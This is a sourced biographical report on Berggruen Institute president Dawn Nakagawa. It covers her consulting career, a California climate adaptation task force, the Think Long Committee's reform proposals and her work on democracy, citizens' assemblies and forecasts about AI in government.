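# Dawn Nakagawa's career and her path to president of the Berggruen Institute

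## Education and career before the Berggruen Institute

Dawn Nakagawa is the president of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank that studies how governments and other institutions should change. She was its first employee. Before that, she worked as a management consultant and then helped run the Pacific Council on International Policy, a foreign-affairs organization.

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010. According to the Institute, it grew out of talks they held in California with scholars, business leaders and political veterans about the global financial crisis, the widespread sense that Western democracies were failing, and the effect of China's rise on international cooperation. Its stated purpose is to develop "systemic solutions to the world's challenges", and it now has centers in Los Angeles, Beijing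 and Venice.

### Degrees and consulting work

Nakagawa has an undergraduate degree from McGill University in Canada and an MBA from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. Her undergraduate degree was in political science, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Dawn Nakagawa* and to biographies from the Democracy & Culture Foundation and the Delphi Economic Forum, which both run conferences in Greece. The Org's *Dawn Nakagawa*, an entry in an online company directory, lists international relations instead.

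Political science is better supported as Nakagawa's field of study. The biographies that give it share so much wording that they probably go back to one text and hardly count as independent sources, but that text very likely came from Nakagawa or her office. The directory is less carefully edited, listing her as president at the top of the page and as executive vice president in the paragraph below. The two accounts may not conflict, since political science departments commonly teach international relations as a branch of the subject.

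None of the biographies gives dates for either degree. The Org lists her at McGill from 1991 to 1994 and at Chicago from 1999 to 2001. It also lists her as starting at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company in 2000, while she was still a student. A summer job between the two years of the MBA, or a wrong date, would explain the overlap.

At McKinsey she worked on growth strategy for Fortune 500 companies. An older biography on LittleSis, a database of links among influential people, lists her industries as high tech, medical devices, biotech, consumer products and retail. Later versions narrow this to high tech and biotech, sometimes with healthcare. The biographies name no clients, which is normal for consulting, so there is no way to judge the work. The Org, an online directory, adds that she rose to engagement manager, the person who runs a client team, and that she spent some time in 2005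 as a consultant at Farmers Insurance. The biographies go straight from McKinsey to the Pacific Council. This omission casts only slight doubt on the Farmers job, because people often leave short jobs out of biographies, but a directory entry alone is weak evidence that she held it.

### The Pacific Council

The Delphi Economic Forum describes Nakagawa's next job, at the Pacific Council on International Policy, as her move into policy. The Council is a nonpartisan organization in Los Angeles that holds discussions and runs projects on international affairs.

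Nakagawa was its executive vice president, from 2006 to 2010 if The Org's dates are right. The Democracy & Culture Foundation's biography credits her with overseeing "all aspects of the organization", which most likely refers to day-to-day management, since an executive vice president usually ranks below a president.

According to the same biography, she drove two "special initiatives", the Energy and Security Committee and the Equitable Globalization Committee. The biography does not describe what either committee produced or who its members were. LittleSis lists the first as the Energy, Environment and Security Committee, and the word "Environment" makes it easier to see how a foreign-affairs organization took on a project about California's climate.

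### The climate adaptation task force

That project, the best-documented part of her time at the Pacific Council, concerned adaptation, or preparing for the effects of a warmer climate. California was already well ahead on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, with a 2006 law, AB 32, that committed the state to bringing them back down to 1990 levels, but it had done much less about adaptation. In November 2008, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered state agencies to work out how climate change would affect their own areas and how they could respond.

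The agencies published their strategy in December 2009, and it drew several complaints. Dan Mazmanian, the University of Southern California professor who was executive director of the Pacific Council's task force, described them in an interview, The Planning Report's *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2011). The agencies had written the strategy among themselves, without including business, and some environmental and local groups felt unheard. The strategy did not specify who should carry out its recommendations. The state was also in a budget crisis, and the agencies had orders not to ask for new money.

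The Pacific Council had set up its own group before any of this appeared. Mazmanian said the group started in the summer of 2009 and was formed because adaptation was too important to go ahead without a voice for the wider public. *Tools for Regulators in a Changing Climate (2020)*, an article in the Georgetown Environmental Law Review on how states plan for climate change, puts the start in early 2009. Mazmanian's date fits better with his statement that the group worked for 15 months, since it released its report in November 2010, but the organizers may well have begun planning earlier.

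The group gained official status on December 2, 2009, the day the agencies released their strategy. The first of the strategy's twelve recommendations, as listed in Legal Planet's *California publishes new report on adapting to climate change impacts* (2009), was to convene an advisory panel that would report by the end of 2010. Schwarzenegger's press release, preserved as PreventionWeb's *USA: California Governor releases comprehensive climate adaptation strategy*, announced that the Pacific Council's task force would serve as the state's Climate Adaptation Advisory Panel. (Nakagawa's biographies call the panel a "council".) The Georgetown article notes that it is unclear whether the agencies had this group in mind when they recommended a panel.

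Mazmanian counted 22 members. *California Sets Adaptation Strategy, Creating Panel, App*, a story in the trade magazine Environmental Protection from the time of the appointment, gives the number as 23, all unpaid. One departure would explain the difference. The members came from the California Chamber of Commerce, industry, the Farm Bureau, environmental and natural-resources groups, civic organizations and environmental-justice groups. One co-chair was William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

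They kept to three hazards:

- rising seas along the state's 1,100 miles of coast
- wildfire
- a shrinking water supply, because the mountain snowpack that holds about a quarter of the state's water reserve was likely to dwindle by the end of the century

The agencies' strategy had covered seven sectors. Mazmanian explained that the science was strongest on these three hazards and that ordinary Californians could easily understand them. The task force focused particularly on infrastructure, since roads and sea walls are investments for 30 to 100 years and the people who approve them have to guess what the climate will be over that time.

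The group also decided to recommend only what every member could accept. Mazmanian called this "a fairly challenging decision rule", and it shaped the result more than anything else. A farm lobby, a business lobby and environmental groups were never going to agree on whether to build a sea wall on Monterey Bay, but they could agree that the state needed a systematic way to compare a sea wall with alternatives such as retreating from the shore or putting buildings on floating foundations. Mazmanian accepted the interviewer's suggestion that the task force had produced a process and no operational recommendations.

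The main one of the report's four recommendations was a Climate Risk Council. Barringer (2010) wrote in *From California, a Game Plan on Climate Change*, a New York Times article on the report, that the council would have five technically expert members appointed by the governor. Mazmanian wanted the council to follow the fast-moving science and put it into a form that cities, developers and public agencies could use, and to write standard methods for judging whether a protective measure was worth its cost. He argued that most of California's thousands of city and county planners have no training in climate science or cost-effectiveness analysis. Barringer added that the council could advise the state's insurance commissioner and private insurers on how to work climate risk into their policies.

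Mazmanian did not go through the other three recommendations in the interview. The Georgetown article groups the report's proposals under data collection, risk assessment, planning and funding. The report's own numbering may differ, because the Climate Risk Council seems to cover both data and risk assessment. On planning, the task force wanted the state to build climate change into all long-term general plans and into public and private development proposals. On funding, it asked for a feasibility study of ways to pay for adaptation, including large public works, and of changes to property insurance that would reward owners for reducing their risk. Even asking for a study went further than the agencies had, because they had been unable to raise the question of new money.

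The report came out on November 22, 2010. Physics Today's *California making plans to adapt to climate change* (2010) gives its title as *Preparing for the Effects of Climate Change—A Strategy for California*. Reilly told Barringer that he saw no high-level instruction for state planners to allow for climate change when they built runways, roads or bridges. The San Francisco and Oakland airports are both at the edge of the bay, barely above sea level. Bay Area Council's *BAC, Climate Adaptation Task Force Keeping California Above Water* records that task force members, including Jim Wunderman, the head of a business association, presented the report in person.

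Very little happened next, and Mazmanian, who called the public reaction "rather muted," blamed mostly outside events. The Copenhagen climate summit had failed to produce the agreement many people expected. (He dated the summit to December 2010, but it took place in December 2009, so it could have reduced interest during the panel's work but did not compete with the report for attention.) Many of the Republicans newly elected to Congress rejected climate science. In California, oil companies had funded Proposition 23, a November 2010 ballot measure attacking AB 32. Voters rejected it, but the fight pulled attention back to mitigation. The state also had a huge budget deficit.

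The report's timing probably did as much damage. Schwarzenegger had said the recommendations would come in July 2010, but they arrived four months late, about six weeks before he left office. The group was soon appealing to the incoming governor, Jerry Brown, according to a PreventionWeb summary of a Los Angeles Times story. Brown had not appointed the panel and had no obligation to it. Mazmanian thought Brown was sympathetic but preoccupied with the budget.

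Later accounts of the report's reception are harsher than Mazmanian's. In The Planning Report's *Safeguarding California* (2016), the interviewer told John Laird, then the state's natural resources secretary, that the study had received "about 48 hours of attention before disappearing". Laird answered by describing the state's own work on sea-level rise. The Georgetown article rates the report above anything else California had produced on adaptation policy up to then, mainly because it dealt with who should decide and how, while earlier efforts had kept asking for more information. The article also faults the report for being short and thinly referenced, and says of the state's response only that the report "was entirely ignored".

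State officials had welcomed the panel's findings as support for their own strategy on sea level, water and forest fires, in a progress report written shortly before the panel published and reproduced in the California Natural Resources Agency's *Climate Change in California*. That reading is fair on the hazards, but it omits the proposal for a new body under the governor, the part that would have required action. In 2014 the Little Hoover Commission, which reviews the workings of California's government, proposed a similar authority to help agencies choose climate data and assess risk.

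### Nakagawa's part in the task force

Nakagawa's role is harder to establish. The Berggruen Institute's biography says she co-directed the project and recruited the task force, as does the older text on LittleSis. The Democracy & Culture Foundation's biography says she co-directed the state advisory body. The Institute's wording is safer, since the Pacific Council had assembled the group months before the state adopted it.

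Mazmanian said in the interview that the Pacific Council asked him to be executive director. He did not mention Nakagawa, and neither did Barringer in her article or the governor in his announcement. These omissions are only weak evidence against her having co-directed the project, because reporters quote chairs and seldom name staff, and Mazmanian was being interviewed about the recommendations. The two titles are also compatible, since a senior officer of the host organization could easily have directed the project with an outside academic who ran the panel. Mazmanian may even be the other co-director, though the biographies do not name one.

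The claim that Nakagawa recruited the group's members is plausible for a similar reason. Mazmanian credited the Pacific Council with bringing the stakeholders together, and she was its executive vice president at the time. If she did recruit them, her choices limited what the group could propose, because every member had to agree. But the evidence comes from biographies published by her employer and by organizations she has worked with. Outside accounts neither confirm nor contradict the claim, and they do not link her to any particular recommendation.

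Nakagawa may have left the project before the task force's report came out in late November 2010, since the Berggruen Institute started that year with her as its first employee. However, The Org lists her as leaving the Pacific Council in 2010 and joining the Institute in 2011, in which case she could have stayed until the report was published.

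## First employee, executive vice president and the Think Long Committee for California

Most biographies date Nakagawa's start at the Berggruen Institute to 2010, while The Org lists 2011. The two dates are probably only a few months apart. A Berggruen Institute biography from September 2021 describes the organization as "launched in 2010 with Dawn as its first employee", which gives the launch year but not the year she started. If the institute launched late in 2010, it could easily have hired her that winter.

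The Org is less reliable on her title. It lists her as executive vice president of the Berggruen Institute from 2011, but in November of that year she was executive director. The Bond Buyer's *Billionaire-Led Committee Proposes California Tax Hikes* quoted her under that title, and Nicolas Berggruen used it when he thanked her in a report he released the same month. A later tax return of Berggruen Governance Inc., a legal entity dating from 2010, also lists her as "former executive director", according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' returns. By 2014 she was executive vice president, according to the filings on ProPublica's *Berggruen Institute* page.

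### The executive vice president's job and Craig Calhoun's presidency

The 2021 biography lists the executive vice president's responsibilities as strategy, communications, program development, finance and operations. This is easy to believe for the early years, because the 2014 filing shows Nakagawa as the only officer or director with a salary from the Institute. The filing names Berggruen as "President/Chairman", but he also ran an international investment company, so Nakagawa very likely managed the Institute from day to day.

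That changed in the summer of 2016, when the sociologist Craig Calhoun left his post as director of the London School of Economics to become the Berggruen Institute's first president. The Institute announced that he would oversee "all aspects of the strategy and operations" and start several new programs, including a $1 million philosophy prize. These duties covered at least two of the five areas listed in Nakagawa's biography. Calhoun then hired Nils Gilman, a historian and administrator from the University of California, Berkeley, as the Institute's first vice president for programs, and Gilman took over at least part of a third area. Nakagawa may have kept handling much of this work under Calhoun, but the list in her biography better fits the years before and after his presidency.

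Calhoun retired on June 30, 2018, and moved to Arizona State University, but stayed on at the Berggruen Institute as a senior advisor for the prize and a book series. The institute formed a committee to run "an extensive international search" for his successor. Its members were Berggruen, co-founder Nathan Gardels, Nakagawa, Gilman, China Center director Song Bing and board member Geoffrey Cowan.

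The search seems to have ended without an appointment. The Institute's tax filings list Calhoun as president every year through 2023, without pay from 2020 on, but he had certainly left the post. ASU Now's *Craig Calhoun, former president of London School of Economics and Political Science* (2018), his new university's announcement, describes the presidency as a previous job, and Berggruen Institute's *Craig Calhoun* lists him only as a senior advisor. The filings probably still named him because nobody had replaced him. Nakagawa and Gilman, both vice presidents in the filings, were the two best-paid staff members from 2018 to 2023, which fits with their running the Institute under Berggruen.

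Nakagawa is the next president on record, but the tax filings don't reliably show when she took over. Grantable's *Berggruen Institute*, which draws on the 2024 filing, still lists her as vice president. The institute could also have been slow to update her title, since its filings kept listing Calhoun as president for five years after he retired.

### The Think Long Committee's blueprint

One of the Institute's first projects was the Think Long Committee for California, which Berggruen and Gardels set up in 2010 to propose reforms to the state's government. Berggruen Institute's *Think Long California*, the project's page, lists 13 members, while the Committee's own report and The Bond Buyer's coverage at the time list 16. The lower count may leave out Berggruen, who chaired the Committee, Matt Fong, who died during the year, and Maria Elena Durazo, a Los Angeles labor leader who abstained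 on the final recommendations, though this is a guess.

The other members included Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the philanthropist Eli Broad, the former secretaries of state Condoleezza Rice and George Shultz, the former governor Gray Davis, and Ronald George, a former chief justice of California. They met monthly for a year and heard from state officials and academics. Robert Hertzberg, a former speaker of the State Assembly, led the work on taxes with Willie Brown and Gerry Parsky. The committee published *A Blueprint to Renew California* on November 21, 2011.

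Its main proposal was a new tax system. The personal income tax had grown from little more than a tenth of state revenue in 1950 to more than half by 2011. High earners pay much of that tax, and their incomes rise and fall with the stock market. State revenue jumped 23 percent in 1999–2000, during the dot-com boom, and lawmakers committed the extra money to permanent spending. In 2008–09 revenue fell 19 percent even though personal income in the state grew by 3 percent. Roughly half of the economy, mainly services such as architects' work, was not subject to sales tax.

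The Committee therefore wanted to tax services and cut the other rates:

| Tax | Rate in 2011 | Proposed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income, top rate | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Corporate income | 8.84% | 7% |
| State sales tax on goods | 5% | 4.5% |
| State sales tax on services | none | about 5%, except health care and education |

Couples would pay no state income tax on their first $45,000, and most deductions would disappear. The Committee expected the package to raise an extra $10 billion a year. The first year's money would pay down state debt. After that, $5 billion a year would go to schools, up to $2.5 billion to higher education, $1.5 billion to counties and $1 billion to cities.

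The Committee's boldest governance proposal was a Citizens Council for Government Accountability. The governor would choose nine of its 13 voting members, and legislative leaders would choose the other four. The council could subpoena witnesses, publish its view of other people's ballot measures, and put its own proposals on the ballot without collecting signatures. A simple majority could propose an ordinary law, and two-thirds could propose a constitutional amendment. The Committee saw the council as a counterweight to short-term politics in Sacramento, though it would have given appointees a power that otherwise requires hundreds of thousands of signatures.

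Many of the Committee's smaller proposals came from other groups. It endorsed a multi-year budgeting plan from California Forward, which was already working on budget reform and shared its analysis. It also endorsed a term-limits measure that business and labor groups had put on the June 2012 ballot.

The Institute lists Berggruen, Gardels and Nakagawa as the project's team. Berggruen's acknowledgments in the blueprint suggest that Gardels was closer to the Committee than Nakagawa was. He thanked Gardels for many hours of work with its members, credited the consultant Joanne Kozberg with keeping the process moving, and thanked Nakagawa for having "capably supported" all of the Institute's efforts. Nakagawa knew the tax plan well enough to defend it in public, telling The Bond Buyer that the Committee put debt repayment first because of the strain on the budget, the precarious credit markets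 and the need for a better credit rating. She also expected the tax increases to cause the most controversy.

### Objections to the tax plan

She was right about that. Dean Vogel, the president of the California Teachers Association, objected that the plan would raise taxes on the poor, cut them for corporations and dismantle Proposition 98, the state's minimum funding law for schools. The state Republican Party objected too, as IVN's *Think Long Proposal Draws Ire of California Teachers Association* reported. Vogel's points about taxes were accurate, but the increase for the poor was small. The Committee estimated that, with all the changes combined, households with incomes under $20,000 would pay an average of $71 more a year.

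He exaggerated a real concession on Proposition 98. The law required the state to make up about $10 billion a year in school funding at an uncertain later date, and the plan replaced that obligation with $5 billion a year starting soon.

Other critics disliked its backers. Greenhut (2012), in *Think Long Comes Up Short*, called most of the blueprint "window dressing" for a tax increase and grouped the Committee with other reform schemes funded by wealthy donors. Berggruen had pledged $20 million to get the plan passed. "The problem with most initiatives is funding," Gardels, speaking for the Committee, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Billionaires want to put big tax hike on the ballot*. "That's not a problem this group will have."

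The Committee answered the charge of self-interest by saying that no lobby had sponsored it, that its members came as "concerned citizens", and that the tax system would stay progressive. Its figures showed households with incomes above $1 million paying $11,478 more on average. But some of the very richest could still have paid less, because the cut in the top rate was worth about $1.8 million a year on a taxable income of $100 million, before counting lost deductions and the new tax on services. The Committee's answer also didn't address the objection that $20 million should not buy anyone a place on the ballot.

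The Committee had planned to put two measures to voters in November 2012, but during that year it turned instead to other groups' measures that were "consistent" with its blueprint, according to FlashReport, a conservative political website. That November, voters passed Proposition 30, which raised income taxes on high earners and so made the state more dependent on revenue the Committee considered too volatile.

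### The 2014 change to ballot initiatives

After the year of deliberation, the Institute reorganized the Committee into working groups to try to get its recommendations adopted. Their clearest success was SB 1253, a law on ballot initiatives that Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Brown approves major changes in initiative process* (2014) described it as the first major change to the initiative process in four decades.

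Until then, the sponsor of an initiative could withdraw it only before filing the signatures, when lawmakers had less reason to bargain because they could not yet be sure it would reach the ballot. After filing enough signatures, the sponsor had a credible threat but could no longer withdraw the measure, even if everyone involved had found a better solution or a drafting mistake.

Capitol Weekly's *Negotiating measures to be withdrawn from the ballot* goes through the new procedure:

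1. The sponsor submits the text to the attorney general, who opens 30 days of public comment. The sponsor can amend the measure during that time, as long as the changes fit its original subject.
2. The sponsor collects signatures for up to 180 days. The old limit was 150.
3. When the sponsor has a quarter of the signatures, the Legislature must arrange a joint public hearing on the measure.
4. The sponsor can withdraw the measure at any time until the secretary of state certifies it for the ballot, 131 days before the election.

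The law also makes it a crime to seek or take money for withdrawing a petition after filing it, and requires the state to post the ten largest donors to the committees on each side.

In May 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, filed more than 600,000 signatures for a California initiative on consumer privacy. He had until June 28 to withdraw it from the November 6 ballot, and he offered to do so if the Legislature passed an acceptable law first. Lawmakers passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on June 28, Brown signed it the same day, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure. Under the old rules he would have lost that option in May. The compromise gave consumers less power to sue companies than the initiative would have. Mactaggart later returned with a stronger measure, Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020.

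The Institute counts the privacy law and a minimum wage law among the results of the 2014 reform, which seems fair at least for the privacy law. The privacy law illustrates a worry from the time about "ghost initiatives", which sponsors launch only to force lawmakers to act. The reform's author, the Senate leader Darrell Steinberg, said in JR Report's *State's Ballot Initiative Process Remade, and Both Parties Agree* (2015) that this "isn't a bad thing", because the alternative was too often an all-or-nothing fight. But collecting enough signatures takes a lot of money, so the new bargaining power goes mainly to rich people and organizations.

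Most Republican senators opposed the bill, and one of them, Joel Anderson, argued that it would restrict people's ability to put measures to voters. The teachers' union feared that a longer signature period would allow more fraud. A member of the working group behind the bill, however, complained in CalWatchdog's *Initiative reform* (2014) that it did not go far enough. Steinberg admitted that he had avoided any issue that might break the bipartisan agreement, including the attorney general's power to write each measure's title and summary.

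The blueprint had also proposed a full year for collecting signatures, a higher signature requirement, and putting constitutional amendments only on general election ballots. Of its proposals, only donor disclosure and the general idea that sponsors and lawmakers should fix a measure together before the vote survived.

Steinberg wrote the bill and the Legislature passed it, so the Institute's page overstates the role of the Committee and its allies by crediting them with its passage. The Los Angeles Times listed the Committee among the supporters, along with leaders of California Common Cause and the League of Women Voters. The idea of reform also predated the Committee's work. Hertzberg had convened a study group on initiatives in 2000, ten years before he joined the Committee, but most of the group's recommendations were not adopted.

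Still, the Committee was clearly a prominent supporter of the law. Berggruen stood with Brown and Steinberg at the signing, according to the League of Women Voters of California's *Governor Brown Signs Ballot Reform Measure*. Neither JR Report nor the Los Angeles Times mentions Nakagawa in its account of the law, so any part she had in the negotiations remains unknown.

### The rainy day fund and the unfinished tax reform

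The Institute also says that the Committee worked with Brown to design a rainy day fund and get it into law. Such a fund sets aside money when revenue is unusually high, so the state has less need to cut services in the next recession. The Committee did not originate this proposal. According to the blueprint, a measure to create the fund, ACA 4, was already due to go before voters in 2014, and the Committee asked only for an earlier vote in 2012. Brown and the Legislature replaced ACA 4 with a new version, Proposition 2, which voters approved in November 2014. The Committee may have helped with the redesign, but the evidence for that is the Institute's own statement.

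Tax reform made much less progress. In 2015 it was the main project of Think Long Committee Inc., the nonprofit that Berggruen's group used for lobbying and ballot campaigns. Siviq's *Think Long Committee Inc*, a copy of that year's tax return, shows $285,752 in lobbying fees. The full amount matches payments to an economics consultancy and a communications firm, so it seems to have paid for modeling the tax changes and preparing to promote them to the public. Steinberg, who had left the Senate, had joined the board. Spending peaked at $653,146 in 2016 and fell to $21,539 the next year, and the nonprofit has had almost no income since. The Institute may have continued the work through other budgets, but its project page still describes the reform as work to complete "in the coming years".

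These tax returns are the best evidence of Nakagawa's role. They list her as the nonprofit's president, and she signed the 2015 return. It reports that she worked 12 hours a week for the Committee and 28 for related organizations, while Berggruen, the Committee's chairman, worked seven hours a week for it. A Berggruen Institute biography on the Democracy & Culture Foundation's website mentions only that she sits on the nonprofit's board.

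The 12-hour figure may be only a rough estimate. The 2024 return, also on Siviq, lists the same figure, though the nonprofit had no income that year and spent $12,010. Nearly all of that went to a fine, probably from the state's campaign-finance and lobbying regulator.

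## Leading the Future of Democracy program

While the Think Long Committee was still working on tax reform in California, Nakagawa took up the broader question of how digital media were changing democracy. In 2016 she launched a project on it with Matt Browne, the founder of Global Progress and a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. The Berggruen Institute describes the project as work with policymakers and academics on how new communications technology affects democratic institutions and how those institutions can adapt. The project was usually called Renovating Democracy for the Digital Age, though some biographies say "Digital Society" instead of "Digital Age".

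### Warnings about social media before the 2016 election

Nakagawa described the project's beginnings in Flaunt's *The Past is Always Tense, the Future Perfect*, a set of interviews with people at the Institute. She said the project had started two years earlier. The interviews probably date from late 2018, because Nicolas Berggruen described the Institute's Beijing center as newly open, and his website (2021) says the center was inaugurated on December 19, 2018.

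By her account, in the fall of 2016, before the US election, the team tried to convince policymakers, including heads of countries, that social media would have a big effect on democracy. They pointed to echo chambers, misinformation, and the way extreme views go viral. "Nobody was listening to us at the time," she said. People started taking the team's calls after Donald Trump won the election and news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

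This story has no outside confirmation because the project's meetings were off the record, but it is believable, since many politicians did come late to the subject. In *The Trans-Atlantic Commission on Election Integrity*, the Institute goes further, counting itself "among the first voices to raise the alarm" and dating the project to early 2016. That is generous, since the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had by then been writing about online echo chambers for well over a decade, and the activist Eli Pariser, who later contributed to the project, had published a popular book on the problem in 2011. The Institute may still have been early in taking the argument to heads of government.

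The start date is also a little uncertain. Berggruen Institute's *The Future of Democracy Project* gives September 2016, which is probably when the meetings began, after some months of planning.

By the time of the Flaunt interview, the Institute had grouped its work under four "Great Transformations", including the future of democracy. Nakagawa said the digital project had run in parallel with this reorganization and clearly belonged in the new program. The Institute has since treated the two as one effort with a single starting date. Browne co-directed the original project with her and then the program, until at least 2020. Later biographies call her co-director without naming a partner, so he may have left.

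### Power, trust and "jury duty for legislation"

In the interview, Nakagawa was less concerned with what happens on social media than with what people now expect from institutions. She argued that every major shift of power since the Magna Carta has produced new institutions. Power had shifted dramatically in the previous 30 years, she said, but people still lived under institutions built for hierarchies that no longer worked.

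She wanted to start with the basic question of what makes people regard an authority as legitimate when information moves through networks. The next step would be to design institutions around the answers and perhaps try them in a small pilot. When she chooses a restaurant, she said, she looks first at the Yelp reviews, but she did not know what the equivalent would be for a government.

Her main example was Italy's Five Star Movement, a party started by a comedian and a web strategist. It used online voting and took ideas for laws from its members. She thought it was trying to prevent elite capture, in which a small group bends an institution to its own interests. She also mentioned the Pirate Party and liquid democracy, a system in which people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to someone they trust and take it back later.

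Nakagawa overstated how different Five Star was. She said its representatives did not hold their own seats but rotated through them according to expertise. But its members of parliament held ordinary seats, although the party limited how many terms they could serve. The party was also a poor example of escaping elite capture, because an association led by the web strategist's son ran its voting platform. Nakagawa did say she was more interested in the party's innovations than in its policies or its chances of lasting.

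She came back to the idea of "jury duty for legislation", in which a large group of randomly chosen people, roughly representative of the country, would study one bill in depth and decide on it. Under the Think Long Committee's blueprint seven years earlier, the governor and legislative leaders would instead have picked the members of its citizens' council.

Nakagawa offered the idea when the interviewer asked how anyone can trust a democratic result when voters are badly informed. She replied that most people do not need to be informed about most issues, as long as they know that the people who studied the issue had no private interest in the result. Such a system would make mistakes, but people could accept them if they believed nobody had corrupted the process.

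This fits John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's argument in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most Americans do not want a larger part in politics and mainly want to keep self-interested people from making the decisions. But Nakagawa's answer depends on people being able to recognize a clean process. In the same interview, she asked whether democracy can survive without a shared narrative, when people do not know which media to trust. Under those conditions, opponents of a citizens' jury could easily persuade their followers that the organizers had rigged it, and the organizers do have real influence, since they choose the experts and word the question.

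She also moved between two versions of the proposal. In one, the jury decides, which takes power away from elected legislators. In the other, it makes recommendations that "would go into what the law is", but legislators could be free to ignore them.

Nakagawa said that she was not pretending to know which ideas were right. She thought power would probably move toward cities, because people find nearby governments more legitimate, and that cities might then choose different forms of democracy. But national governments would first have to become much less powerful, and she did not expect that to happen easily.

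### Her forecast of an elected AI

When the interviewer also asked whether AI had a role in government, Nakagawa said that people would tolerate human error less as AI spread. She argued that if a machine drives more safely than a person who might fall asleep at the wheel, using the machine starts to look like an ethical duty. She expected the same reasoning to reach government, parts of which would be "very much run by AI systems", and said this was already happening in criminal justice and economic systems. This exaggerated AI's role in the courts, where American judges were using software to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending but still made the decisions themselves.

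She then predicted a campaign to elect an AI to a representative seat. It would start as a game, and then people would ask why they could not have a representative that never breaks down or has affairs.

This was a forecast, and she did not say that she wanted it to come true. She was imagining what voters would say when she praised the machine. She herself agreed that replacing people with technology mostly brings better results and fewer mistakes. She did not discuss who would set an elected AI's goals or how voters would know that nobody had tampered with it, though those would be the main questions under her own standard for a trustworthy process.

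She was right about the campaigns, and the first had already taken place. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI guide its policy, and lost. In Britain's 2024 general election the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", using a chatbot to collect voters' views and shape his positions, and got 179 votes. Both legal candidates were human, and neither campaign got much beyond the game stage.

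An AI joined Albania's government without an election in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named a system called Diella minister for public procurement. He said it would keep government contracts free of corruption, much the same case that Nakagawa had expected voters to make.

### The working groups and the 2020 report

In 2019 the program organized its work into three groups. Anthony Giddens, a former director of the London School of Economics, and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, chaired the group on social cohesion and the public square. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chaired the group on social media. Gardels and Mario Monti, a former prime minister of Italy, chaired the group on redesigning democratic institutions. The groups met in London, Palo Alto and Madrid that spring. Two of them then met together for the first time at the Rockefeller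 Foundation's center in Bellagio, Italy, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Future of Democracy Convenes Working Groups for the First Time*.

The result was the Berggruen Institute's *Renewing Democracy in the Digital Age* (2020), which mainly argues that people now expect more control over public decisions than an election every few years can give them. The report compares voting to shopping, since candidates market themselves and voters "purchase" one, then have little to do until the next election. It proposes a "citizenship democracy", in which people take part between elections and learn the skills to do so, such as compromising with people who hold different values.

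The specific proposals came from individual contributors:

- a legal duty of care for social media platforms, which would make them responsible for protecting users from harm
- new taxes on internet giants to pay for accountable media
- public funding for journalism
- stronger antitrust enforcement
- a citizens' chamber in the European Parliament
- a youth environmental service

Britain later adopted a version of the first proposal in its Online Safety Act of 2023, but the program deserves little credit because William Perrin, the contributor who wrote it, had already been developing the idea for a British foundation.

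Giddens, Thorning-Schmidt and Gardels signed the report as co-chairs of the project and said it did not necessarily reflect a consensus of the participants. The report lists Nakagawa and Browne on the project team without crediting them with particular passages, but its diagnosis, that institutions have not kept up with society, is close to hers. It also uses Five Star and liquid democracy as examples of innovation, as she had in the interview.

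The two accounts differ on how much people want to take part. The report describes "a pent-up demand for participation", while Nakagawa had described a system that would let most people leave an issue to others. Citizens' assemblies can fit both views, which may be one reason they became more important in the program's later work. The Institute now promotes them in *Renovating Democracy* as "participation without populism". In a report for the Institute, Carsten Berg, one of the program's fellows, called the European Union's citizens' panels a milestone for how the EU governs itself.

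### The Noema essay and the French conventions

Nakagawa made her fullest case for citizens' assemblies in *Putting The Public Back In Public Policy*, an essay she wrote with Marjan Ehsassi, another of the program's fellows, for the Institute's magazine Noema. The essay discusses a French convention on end-of-life care. It dates from 2023, after the convention reported in April and apparently before the end of that summer.

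President Emmanuel Macron had asked the convention to reconsider a 2016 law that lets doctors keep some dying patients under deep sedation until death but does not allow them to help patients die. The convention brought together 184 residents from every region of France, who met for 27 days between December 2022 and spring 2023. Seventy-six percent favored allowing help to die under strict conditions, through assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, or euthanasia, in which someone else gives it. Ninety-two percent approved the final report.

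The second figure is more impressive. If the same people voted both times, at least two-thirds of those who did not support changing the law still approved the report. The 76 percent is less surprising, because for years opinion polls in France had shown large majorities in favor of a change.

Nakagawa and Ehsassi were more interested in what happened to the members. At the first session, some refused to sit near people who disagreed with them. A Muslim technology consultant named Bintou said that her position had rested on her faith but that humanistic arguments increasingly influenced her. Etienne Barou, a volunteer firefighter, had doubted he had anything to contribute but left more confident. A woman named Pascale, who had not voted in years, said the government usually treated people "like sheep".

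The essay also covers France's earlier convention on climate change. Thirteen of its members later ran in regional elections, including four who had never voted before. One, the architect William Aucant, won a seat on a regional council. Nakagawa and Ehsassi concluded from such cases that assemblies turn disengaged people into active citizens, and that spreading them widely could "cure the deep polarization, populism and pessimism" of modern societies.

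The evidence for this is thin, because it consists almost entirely of what participants said about themselves and the essay has no comparison group. People who agree to give up many weekends for a public duty may already be more open to change than those who decline. Pascale and the four candidates who had never voted count somewhat against this explanation, because they were not political enthusiasts.

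The thirteen candidates are the best evidence in the essay, because running for office is an action rather than a reported feeling. Almost 9 percent of the climate convention's 150 members ran, a far higher rate than in the general population. But the convention had made its members minor celebrities, which gave parties a reason to recruit them. An ordinary local assembly would probably not have the same effect.

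A controlled study gives firmer support to part of the argument. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. A control group answered the same questions without taking part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reported that the participants moved much closer together on policy and became much less hostile toward the other party. Structured discussion can therefore reduce polarization among participants, but the essay makes a larger claim about lasting changes in how people live as citizens.

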